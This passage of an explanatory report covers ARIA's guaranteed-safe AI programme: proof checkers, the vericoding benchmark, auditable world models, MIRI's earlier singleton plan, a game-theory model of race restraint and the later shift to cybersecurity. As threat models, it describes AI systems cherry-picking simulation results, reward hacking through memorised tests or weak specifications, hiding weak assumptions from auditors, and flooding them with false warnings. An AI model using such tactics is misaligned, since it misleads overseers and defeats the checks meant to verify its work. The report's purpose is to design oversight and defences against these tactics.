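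If an AI suggests a cut at 19%, the bounds for the two pieces are 1.30% and 1.448%, and the job is finished. A simple program that always cuts in half needs four pieces. A foolish or hostile suggestion would waste time, but it couldn't make the algorithm accept a wrong bound. Dalrymple also thinks an AI in this role has little opportunity to coordinate with other AIs or gain power.

Statistical estimates are harder to check because they come without a proof. An AI that reports the overload rate in 200,000 simulated evenings might have run the simulation many times and picked the most favorable result. The revised version of Dalrymple's plan suggests that the AI hand over a full record of the run and take its random numbers from a public source it doesn't control. A checker can then confirm that the random numbers match the source and that the AI followed the procedure.

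In 2023 it was still doubtful whether machines could find hard proofs. Google DeepMind gave an early answer in July 2024, when it announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean too, so a computer could check every step, and people can accept the theorems without trusting AlphaProof or following its reasoning.

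Programs with proofs are closer to what guaranteed safe AI requires. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write them. "Vericoding" is their term for writing code with a proof that it meets a formal specification, as opposed to "vibe coding", which starts from a description in ordinary language and may produce bugs. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages, including 6,174 new problems, and tested off-the-shelf models on them.

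| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus/Rust | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The 82% that Tegmark reported in November 2025 is therefore the result for the highest-scoring language, which accounts for about a quarter of the problems. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does much of the proving, whereas in Lean the person writing the proof usually has to supply more of the argument. That probably explains part of the gap between the languages, although the problems may also differ in difficulty.

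These scores date from September 2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since. Bursuc and colleagues found that the success rate on pure verification in Dafny, where the task is to prove things about code rather than write it, had already risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

AI companies have their own reason to care about proofs. They train models on automatically scored tasks, and models often learn to "reward hack", which means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, a program can pass a fixed set of tests by memorising the answers. In the interview with ARIA, Dalrymple pointed out that a proof checker is much harder to exploit, because the code has to be correct in every case, not just the tested ones. He hoped companies would train models on ARIA's open-source tools, which would make the tools more useful. By the time of the interview, he expected general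 frontier models to acquire many of the skills his programme needed without special training from ARIA, which is why ARIA cancelled its machine-learning project.

An AI that is good at mathematics may not be good at proving that a physical system is safe. Ammann notes that proof effort has always scaled badly with the size of the system. She thinks a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, which is why the programme relies on neural certificates. She also wants proof checkers that run in parallel, close to the models that produce the proofs, so that they can keep up with many AI agents at once. The drawback is that a fast parallel checker is likely to be more complicated than a few hundred lines of simple code, and people have to trust it completely.

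### Does the specification say what people meant?

The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, has several versions, some of which allow an outside force to act on the fluid. A proof checker can confirm a correct proof of either kind, but it can't determine which version someone meant to ask about. Mathematicians see the difference between these versions at once, but it is much harder to see whether ten pages of logic correctly express the sentence "nobody comes to harm".

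The vericoding benchmark doesn't measure whether models can write specifications, because it gives them the specifications. Bursuc and colleagues found that adding a description in ordinary language did not significantly improve the results. This makes sense if a model only has to satisfy the formal text, but it also means that a program can get a perfect score by satisfying a faulty specification. For the same reason, an AI that learns from a proof checker can still reward hack by exploiting a weak specification. The checker would have accepted the program in Lahiri's example that always returned an empty list.

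AI can also translate ordinary language into formal statements. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to train it, based on Szegedy's work:

1. A language model extracts definitions and theorems from the mathematical literature and writes formal versions.
2. Part of its training consists of translating a statement into formal language and back again, to see whether it survives. People also supply a small number of translations they have verified.
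3. A second AI tries to prove the formal statements.
4. If it proves one, and the statement turns out to be useful for proving the same sort of things as the original, the system treats the translation as correct and trains on it.

The condition about usefulness matters because a bad translation is often easier to prove than a good one. Suppose an AI translates "the cable never overloads" as "whenever demand is both ordinary and peak, the load is at most 10 MW". The proof is trivial because demand is never both, and the statement would be true even if the cable overloaded. Mathematicians would soon notice such a mistake because they couldn't derive anything interesting from the statement. This test is much weaker for a safety specification, which doesn't have a library of later theorems that depend on it. Translating the statement back into English would expose the error in this case, unless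 the translator made the same mistake in both directions.

Some tasks avoid the problem because something else can serve as the specification. If an AI translates an old program from C to Rust, the new program only has to do what the old one did. Ammann cites a related test in which Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. But if the old program has bugs, a faithful copy will have them too. Dalrymple and colleagues would like AI to infer what such software was intended to do and then write a version without bugs. The AI would have to guess which of the program's oddities are mistakes and which its users rely on, and only the users can say whether it guessed correctly.

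Dalrymple acknowledges that people judge formal statements badly, even ones only a few hundred lines long, but he has three reasons for hope. The best formal definitions may be surprisingly short. AI assistants can help, although he warns that their summaries can't replace understanding the formal text, since language models are often untruthful. And code review already works on an enormous scale. By his account, at least three people have reviewed each of the several billion lines in Google's codebase.

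The comparison with Google is more encouraging about the amount of work than about the result. If three reviewers work independently and each catches 80% of errors, together they miss 0.2³, or 0.8%, so about eight errors get through in a set of models and specifications that starts with 1,000. Google can find many of its remaining bugs by running the software and repairing what breaks, but a planner looking for an easy or harmful loophole may need only one of the eight. It is also doubtful that the reviewers would miss errors independently, because an error subtle enough to deceive one expert, or one that an AI has chosen for that purpose, will probably deceive the other two.

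### Testing an AI's account of the world

World models have one advantage over specifications because observations can show that a model is wrong. The town can compare a forecast of demand with its meter readings, but no meter measures what the residents ought to count as harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which look like ordinary code but include random events. People can read such programs fairly easily, particularly if the language model was trained on human-written code. The researchers expect accuracy to be the main difficulty. The alternative, training a network directly on data, tends to produce models that make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations, where safety matters most.

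Dalrymple is willing to give up some accuracy to keep the model readable. Let L stand for what an AI has learned, H for what people understand and W for effects on the world. An ordinary AI system goes straight from L to W. Dalrymple would split that path into two steps:

L → H → W

People throw away whatever they can't understand, so nothing the AI has learned can affect the world through the model unless people have understood it. He thinks this is feasible for world models but not for policies, and compares the two to Go, where the rules are simple but the best play is beyond human understanding.

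In the town, an AI might learn to predict the chance of a peak hour to within one percentage point every evening, using a method that none of the auditors can follow. The auditors would discard the method and keep the range of 10% to 20%. The town would then need larger batteries than the AI's forecast would have required, but it could explain its guarantee to anyone.

Discarding what the AI knows is safe only if the remaining model still allows for it. Suppose the AI had also found, by equally obscure means, that the chance of a peak rises to 25% on certain evenings in January. If the auditors ignore this too, their range is wrong, and on those evenings the cautious controller's risk is 2.73%, above the 2% limit. The auditors need to take the AI's warning seriously without understanding the reason for it, for example by widening the range. But an AI could abuse that deference by giving so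 many false warnings that the model became too cautious for anything useful to pass.

ARIA's criteria for early demonstrations should make AI-written models easier to test. Dalrymple looked for areas where scientists already agree on the basics, good measurements are available, and small differences in starting conditions don't lead to large errors in the predictions. He also wanted an existing method to compare against, and a family of problems ranging from almost trivial to currently impractical. Engineers could then test an AI's way of modelling grids on small grids, where they know the answers, before anyone relied on it for a national one.

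Such tests are least informative about rare events. A model could beat the existing forecasts on 999 evenings out of 1,000 and still be badly wrong about a cold snap on the remaining evening, which is the kind of event the guarantee is mostly meant to cover. For these events, the town has to depend on experts to look for causes missing from the model, and they will increasingly need AI's help to do so.

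Soares describes the problem with that kind of help when discussing a different proposal, which is to train a second AI to report what the first one knows. If the first becomes much more capable, the second may no longer understand it. If the second keeps up, it is also very capable, and the developers have to ask whether they can trust its reports. They would face the same question with an AI that explains a superhuman world model to auditors. This is a good reason to keep the modelling assistants near human level for as long as is practical.

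### What still depends on alignment

Somebody asked Dalrymple whether people should instead plan to build AI they could trust without vetting every change to its world model. He said he would prefer that, because he would rather treat AIs as something like virtuous moral agents than as safety-critical machinery, which is close to what Yudkowsky had wanted from a Friendly AI. But he feared that nobody would succeed in time unless a plan like his own first provided a defence that required less insight into what makes an AI good.

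Ammann acknowledges in her 2026 thesis that people would still have much to do. As AI takes over more of the proving, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She hopes that better tools will let a small human team direct and audit a much larger fleet of AI agents.

Ammann assumes that AI agents can greatly speed up formal work without anyone trusting them blindly, but adds that the size of the benefit "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". An honest assistant saves auditors work by pointing them to the weakest assumption in a model. If a dishonest one buried that assumption under a hundred harmless edge cases, the auditors would have to search the whole model themselves. Her open questions therefore include whether to assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

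## Would one project build it first, or would it spread domain by domain?

The frontier models that Ammann hopes to steer come from competing companies that ARIA doesn't control. The founders of the Friendly AI programme expected something like this. They thought whoever built the first superintelligence would determine the future, so they wanted a careful team to build it first.

### One careful team

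The plan follows from Yudkowsky's idea of a seed AI. If such a machine can become superintelligent within weeks, a rival six months behind will never catch up. The machine could then stop anyone from building another. It would become what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level of world order. (A democratic world government would also be a singleton, so the word doesn't imply tyranny.) If the machine's goals were good, it would protect people from every badly designed AI that might have come later, but nobody could replace it if its goals were bad.

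Fox and Sotala's *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* reduced the institute's strategy to two steps: develop the perfect theory, then turn it into a working AI before anyone else builds one. They saw no reason to expect success at the second step. The institute led in Friendliness theory because hardly anybody else was working on it, but that lead would not help it finish before less careful teams. People at the institute had told them that the theory would be an advantage because it would settle basic questions of AI design that other teams were getting wrong. Fox and Sotala replied that most of the engineering would remain, and would involve compromises that the proof didn't cover.

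In a conversation that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky defended the strategy to three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He thought another project could build the AI instead, but only if it had taken the danger seriously from the start. He had little hope of making an ordinary AI project safe at the last minute by giving it a set of safety results.

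Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, raised the objection that a non-profit could hardly build a Friendly AI before the rest of the world built some other kind, and called it quite reasonable. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think in those terms, and that he saw a problem and tried to pull resources towards it. That explains his motives but doesn't make the plan more likely to work.

Karnofsky thought the problem was far too hard for one small team. He wanted it to become an academic field like string theory, with a large and decentralised community. Yudkowsky said he would like that better if he could imagine how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an unfriendly one five years earlier. He estimated that getting the goal right was only 10% of the work, and that the other 90% was building the rest of the AI to an unusually rigorous standard.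 Publishing that 90% would also help less careful teams, which is a serious problem for an open field. But secrecy also made it harder for MIRI to recruit enough people to win a race.

Another objection is that no small group should hold so much power, even if its AI works. When Yudkowsky asked how an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted might still go wrong, Karnofsky answered that the wrong person might get hold of it. He also pointed out that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology, often with governments taking control of it.

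Coherent extrapolated volition was partly an answer to this worry, since the AI would serve everybody's extrapolated wishes instead of its makers'. But the rest of the world would have to trust that the makers had built it that way, and would have had no say in whether to switch it on.

### One large system, for a limited time

Dalrymple's open agency architecture, a plan he posted in 2022 for ending the period of acute danger, was nearly as ambitious. A single verified policy would assign narrower tasks to short-lived systems below it. Dalrymple expected the policy to spend an initial period building "planetary-scale infrastructure".

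He wanted control over this system to be shared much more widely than under the older plan. A founding coalition would run it, and the people affected would negotiate over its aims with the help of a program that searched for fair compromises. They would then read reports on what would happen with and without the proposed policy, and decide by some form of vote whether to deploy it. The coalition would set a time limit, perhaps of some decades. A longer limit would leave more time to solve alignment properly but risk locking in bad decisions for longer.

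So the system would have something like a singleton's power for a fixed term, with a proof that it would give that power up. A commenter on the post called the plan far too ambitious because nobody had ever steered any world, and suggested starting with simulated worlds much simpler than ours. The reply agreed about starting with simpler worlds.

### When would rivals agree to wait?

By 2024 the plan had a much smaller first step. Dalrymple wanted ARIA's programme to show that a verified AI system could outperform existing methods in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. He hoped this would persuade scientists that the approach was practical, and that governments would then agree to use the most powerful AI only in systems with quantitative guarantees. The agreement would last until the world could defend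 itself against rogue AIs.

He thought rivals could rationally accept this if it took less than 15 years, and if the verified systems meanwhile delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI. These figures come from a simple game in which two players each choose once between a safe design and a mainstream one. The main assumptions are:

- A mainstream design ends in a catastrophic accident with probability 50%, and a safe design with probability 0.6%.
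- If only one player chooses the mainstream design, that player wins the race 95% of the time.
- An accident is worth 0 to both players. Winning the race with a mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 1, and losing to one is worth 0.1.
- A safe design benefits both players almost equally, whoever wins. It is worth α, which is less than 1 because the players give up most of AI's economic value for T years.

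If α₀ is the share of that value they keep while they wait, then

α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Here γ is 1/1.0533, which discounts each year at the American interest rate of the time. Dalrymple's estimate for a successful programme was a wait of 10 years with 16.9% of the value kept, which makes α about 66%. The expected payoffs to each player are then:

| | The other player chooses safe | The other player chooses mainstream |
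|---|---|---|
| **Choose safe** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Choose mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If one player commits to safety, the other does best to commit too, because breaking the agreement makes victory likely but also carries a 50% chance of disaster. If one races, the other does best to race, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. On these payoffs, a player should commit only if it thinks there is at least a 57% chance that the other will.

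That is a modest amount of trust between two players, but there may be more than two. If there are nine rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the agreement, each would have to be about 94% likely to commit.

A later version of Dalrymple's thesis gives figures for how people saw the safe route in 2024 and how they might see it after a successful programme. Putting them into the same formulas gives:

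| | Years of waiting | Value kept meanwhile | Both choose safe | One breaks the agreement (payoff to that player) | Both choose mainstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Perception after success | 13 | 6% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Reality after success | 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.28 |

In the top row, both players would rather race than wait 30 years together. In the middle row, keeping the agreement is only slightly better than breaking it.

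The length of the wait matters much more than the share of value kept during it, because about 59% of all the discounted value is still to come after 10 years. Even if verified systems were worth nothing in the meantime, the agreement could hold for a wait of up to about 13 years. Keeping 5% of the value extends this to about 14 years, and keeping 20% extends it to about 18, so the conditions of 15 years and 5% are slightly generous.

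The conclusion also depends heavily on the 50% chance of an accident, which Dalrymple chose as the least confident estimate. A player who put the chance at 20% would expect 0.79 from breaking the agreement and 0.66 from keeping it. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. With a 10-year wait, the agreement is stable only if the players put the chance of an accident above about 34%. That threshold would fall to about 9% if they discounted the future at 1% a year.

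This is a problem for starting with one domain. A successful demonstration on a power grid might convince governments that the safe route is short and profitable, but it would give them no reason to think the mainstream route is deadly or to care more about the distant future.

The players also choose only once, which is unrealistic. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on arms and technology races, points out that a static model can't show whether the threat of retaliation would sustain an agreement, or how the incentives change over time. Repeated dealings could make cooperation easier than Dalrymple's model suggests, or harder if the reward for breaking the agreement grew as AI improved.

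### What ARIA changed

ARIA gave the programme £59 million and divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. It meant the £18 million for machine learning to go to a single British non-profit with very strong security. Dalrymple expected the non-profit's results to make AI both safer and easier to misuse, so he wanted even most of its algorithmic ideas kept secret. The plan to spread domain by domain still centred on one trusted institution, for much the same reason that MIRI had worried about publishing.

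ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably choose none of them, because ordinary frontier models seemed likely to make the teams' work unnecessary. In a November 2025 interview with ARIA, he recalled that the agency's technology chief then asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" ARIA stopped the process and put the money into tools.

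ARIA later cancelled the second round of funding for physical applications such as power grids, though existing projects could finish. The round was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI to the public than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make the riskiest models openly available, but ARIA said the pace of progress had shown this to be false. This is a more serious setback than the loss of the machine-learning project, because a gatekeeper gives little protection if people can also use the model without it.

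Dalrymple then became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann, who had worked on it since before it began, replaced him as director. With a timely international agreement on gatekeepers now less likely, Ammann writes in her May 2026 thesis that the programme will try to make society more resilient instead. She expects it to have an effect through the verified systems it pays for, free tools that others can build on, and evidence that changes what engineers and regulators believe is possible. Only the last has much in common with the original hope of an agreement. The programme ends in 2027, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come later, from other people.

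The first target is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's favourite example in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for the connections that control power grids, water systems and air traffic, many of which once ran over dedicated wires and now use the internet. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* compares AI-assisted hacking to the millennium bug, which did little damage because thousands of teams had worked on it beforehand, though this time nobody knows the date by which the work must be done.

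Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice *ARIA* (2026) offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each "blue team" that would build verified software, and £2 million to £3 million to a "red team" that would attack it. The call closed in July. By December 2026 ARIA was accepting further proposals on a rolling basis, with teams to work in eight-week sprints. It had not yet announced who won the first round, so there are no results from the new direction so far.

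The earlier applications have produced mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their work, and is now developing systems with industrial partners.

Verification is also spreading without ARIA. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists several companies that use AI to verify software and chips, or plan to. One, Harmonic, had its AI agent fix bugs in a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, then prove that a faster version gives the same results. Another, SF-Tensor, is writing a formal description of the language that Nvidia's chips run, so that it can prove programs for them correct. Engineers already know how to write a world model and a specification in these areas, so these examples are weak evidence that the method will spread to medicine or to general assistants.

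### Who would be held back?

The obvious objection to going domain by domain is that it doesn't restrain anyone who builds a powerful AI without a guarantee. A verified firewall, for example, doesn't stop any AI company from carrying on as before. By contrast, the first superintelligence in the older plan would have stopped its rivals, and the coalition's system in Dalrymple's 2022 plan would have ended the danger from them.

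Ammann's answer is resilience, which means making such an AI less able to do damage. Suppose a rogue AI attacks 20 electricity companies and has an independent 50% chance of shutting down each one. If 18 of them install verified software that cuts this chance to 1%, the chance of at least one shutdown only falls from nearly 100% to 79%, but the chance of ten or more falls from 59% to almost zero. Partial adoption is therefore a very good defence against an attacker who needs many successes, but a poor one if a single success is enough.

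The example assumes that the attacks are digital and that the failures are independent. An AI that talked an engineer into opening the gates, or helped somebody make a biological virus, would not need to get past the firewall. An AI that the electricity companies had installed themselves would already be inside it. Resilience adds the most safety against AIs that are dangerous but not overwhelmingly capable, but Yudkowsky worried mainly about AIs that are.

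Sharing the costs of verification might persuade more companies to adopt it voluntarily. ARIA releases its tools as open source, so a company that wants a guarantee doesn't have to pay for the basic research. Dalrymple also looked for applications where unreliability was already holding AI back. A verified system may have no unverified competitors there, because nobody would let an ordinary language model run a power station, for example.

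But Fox and Sotala's argument about races still applies wherever customers will accept an AI without a guarantee. Easier proofs reduce the work needed to be careful without making carelessness less profitable. They also do little for general-purpose models, since nobody yet knows what to prove about them.

An international treaty could restrain companies and governments directly, and guarantees might make one easier to enforce. Dalrymple hoped that countries would use ARIA's tools to check certificates from one another's AI systems. A government could even prove that its AI met an agreed specification without handing over the AI, by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why. Even as Cold War rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons, according to *In Which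 Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025).

A certificate shows that one system meets the rules, but not that its owner has no other system in an undeclared data centre. To find that out, inspectors would have to track chips and large training runs, much as they would to enforce the halt that MIRI calls for. A treaty of this kind would therefore need most of its inspection system whether or not anyone could prove an AI safe. With proofs, though, the parties could permit some systems, which might make the treaty easier to sign.

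Time is short for building such institutions. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects this to take "years or decades", though he thinks progress can be gradual and the first steps have already happened. Dalrymple allowed about 14 years for the whole period of restraint in his model, and he has since found AI moving faster than he expected.

National law is not close to requiring quantitative guarantees either, at least in Britain, which funds the largest programme to develop them. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth*, which lists gaps in the country's approach to AI. Britain lacks, among other things, a definition of acceptable risk, independent verification of companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to stop dangerous systems.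 A regulator would need all four to enforce a limit like Dalrymple's one in 10,000.
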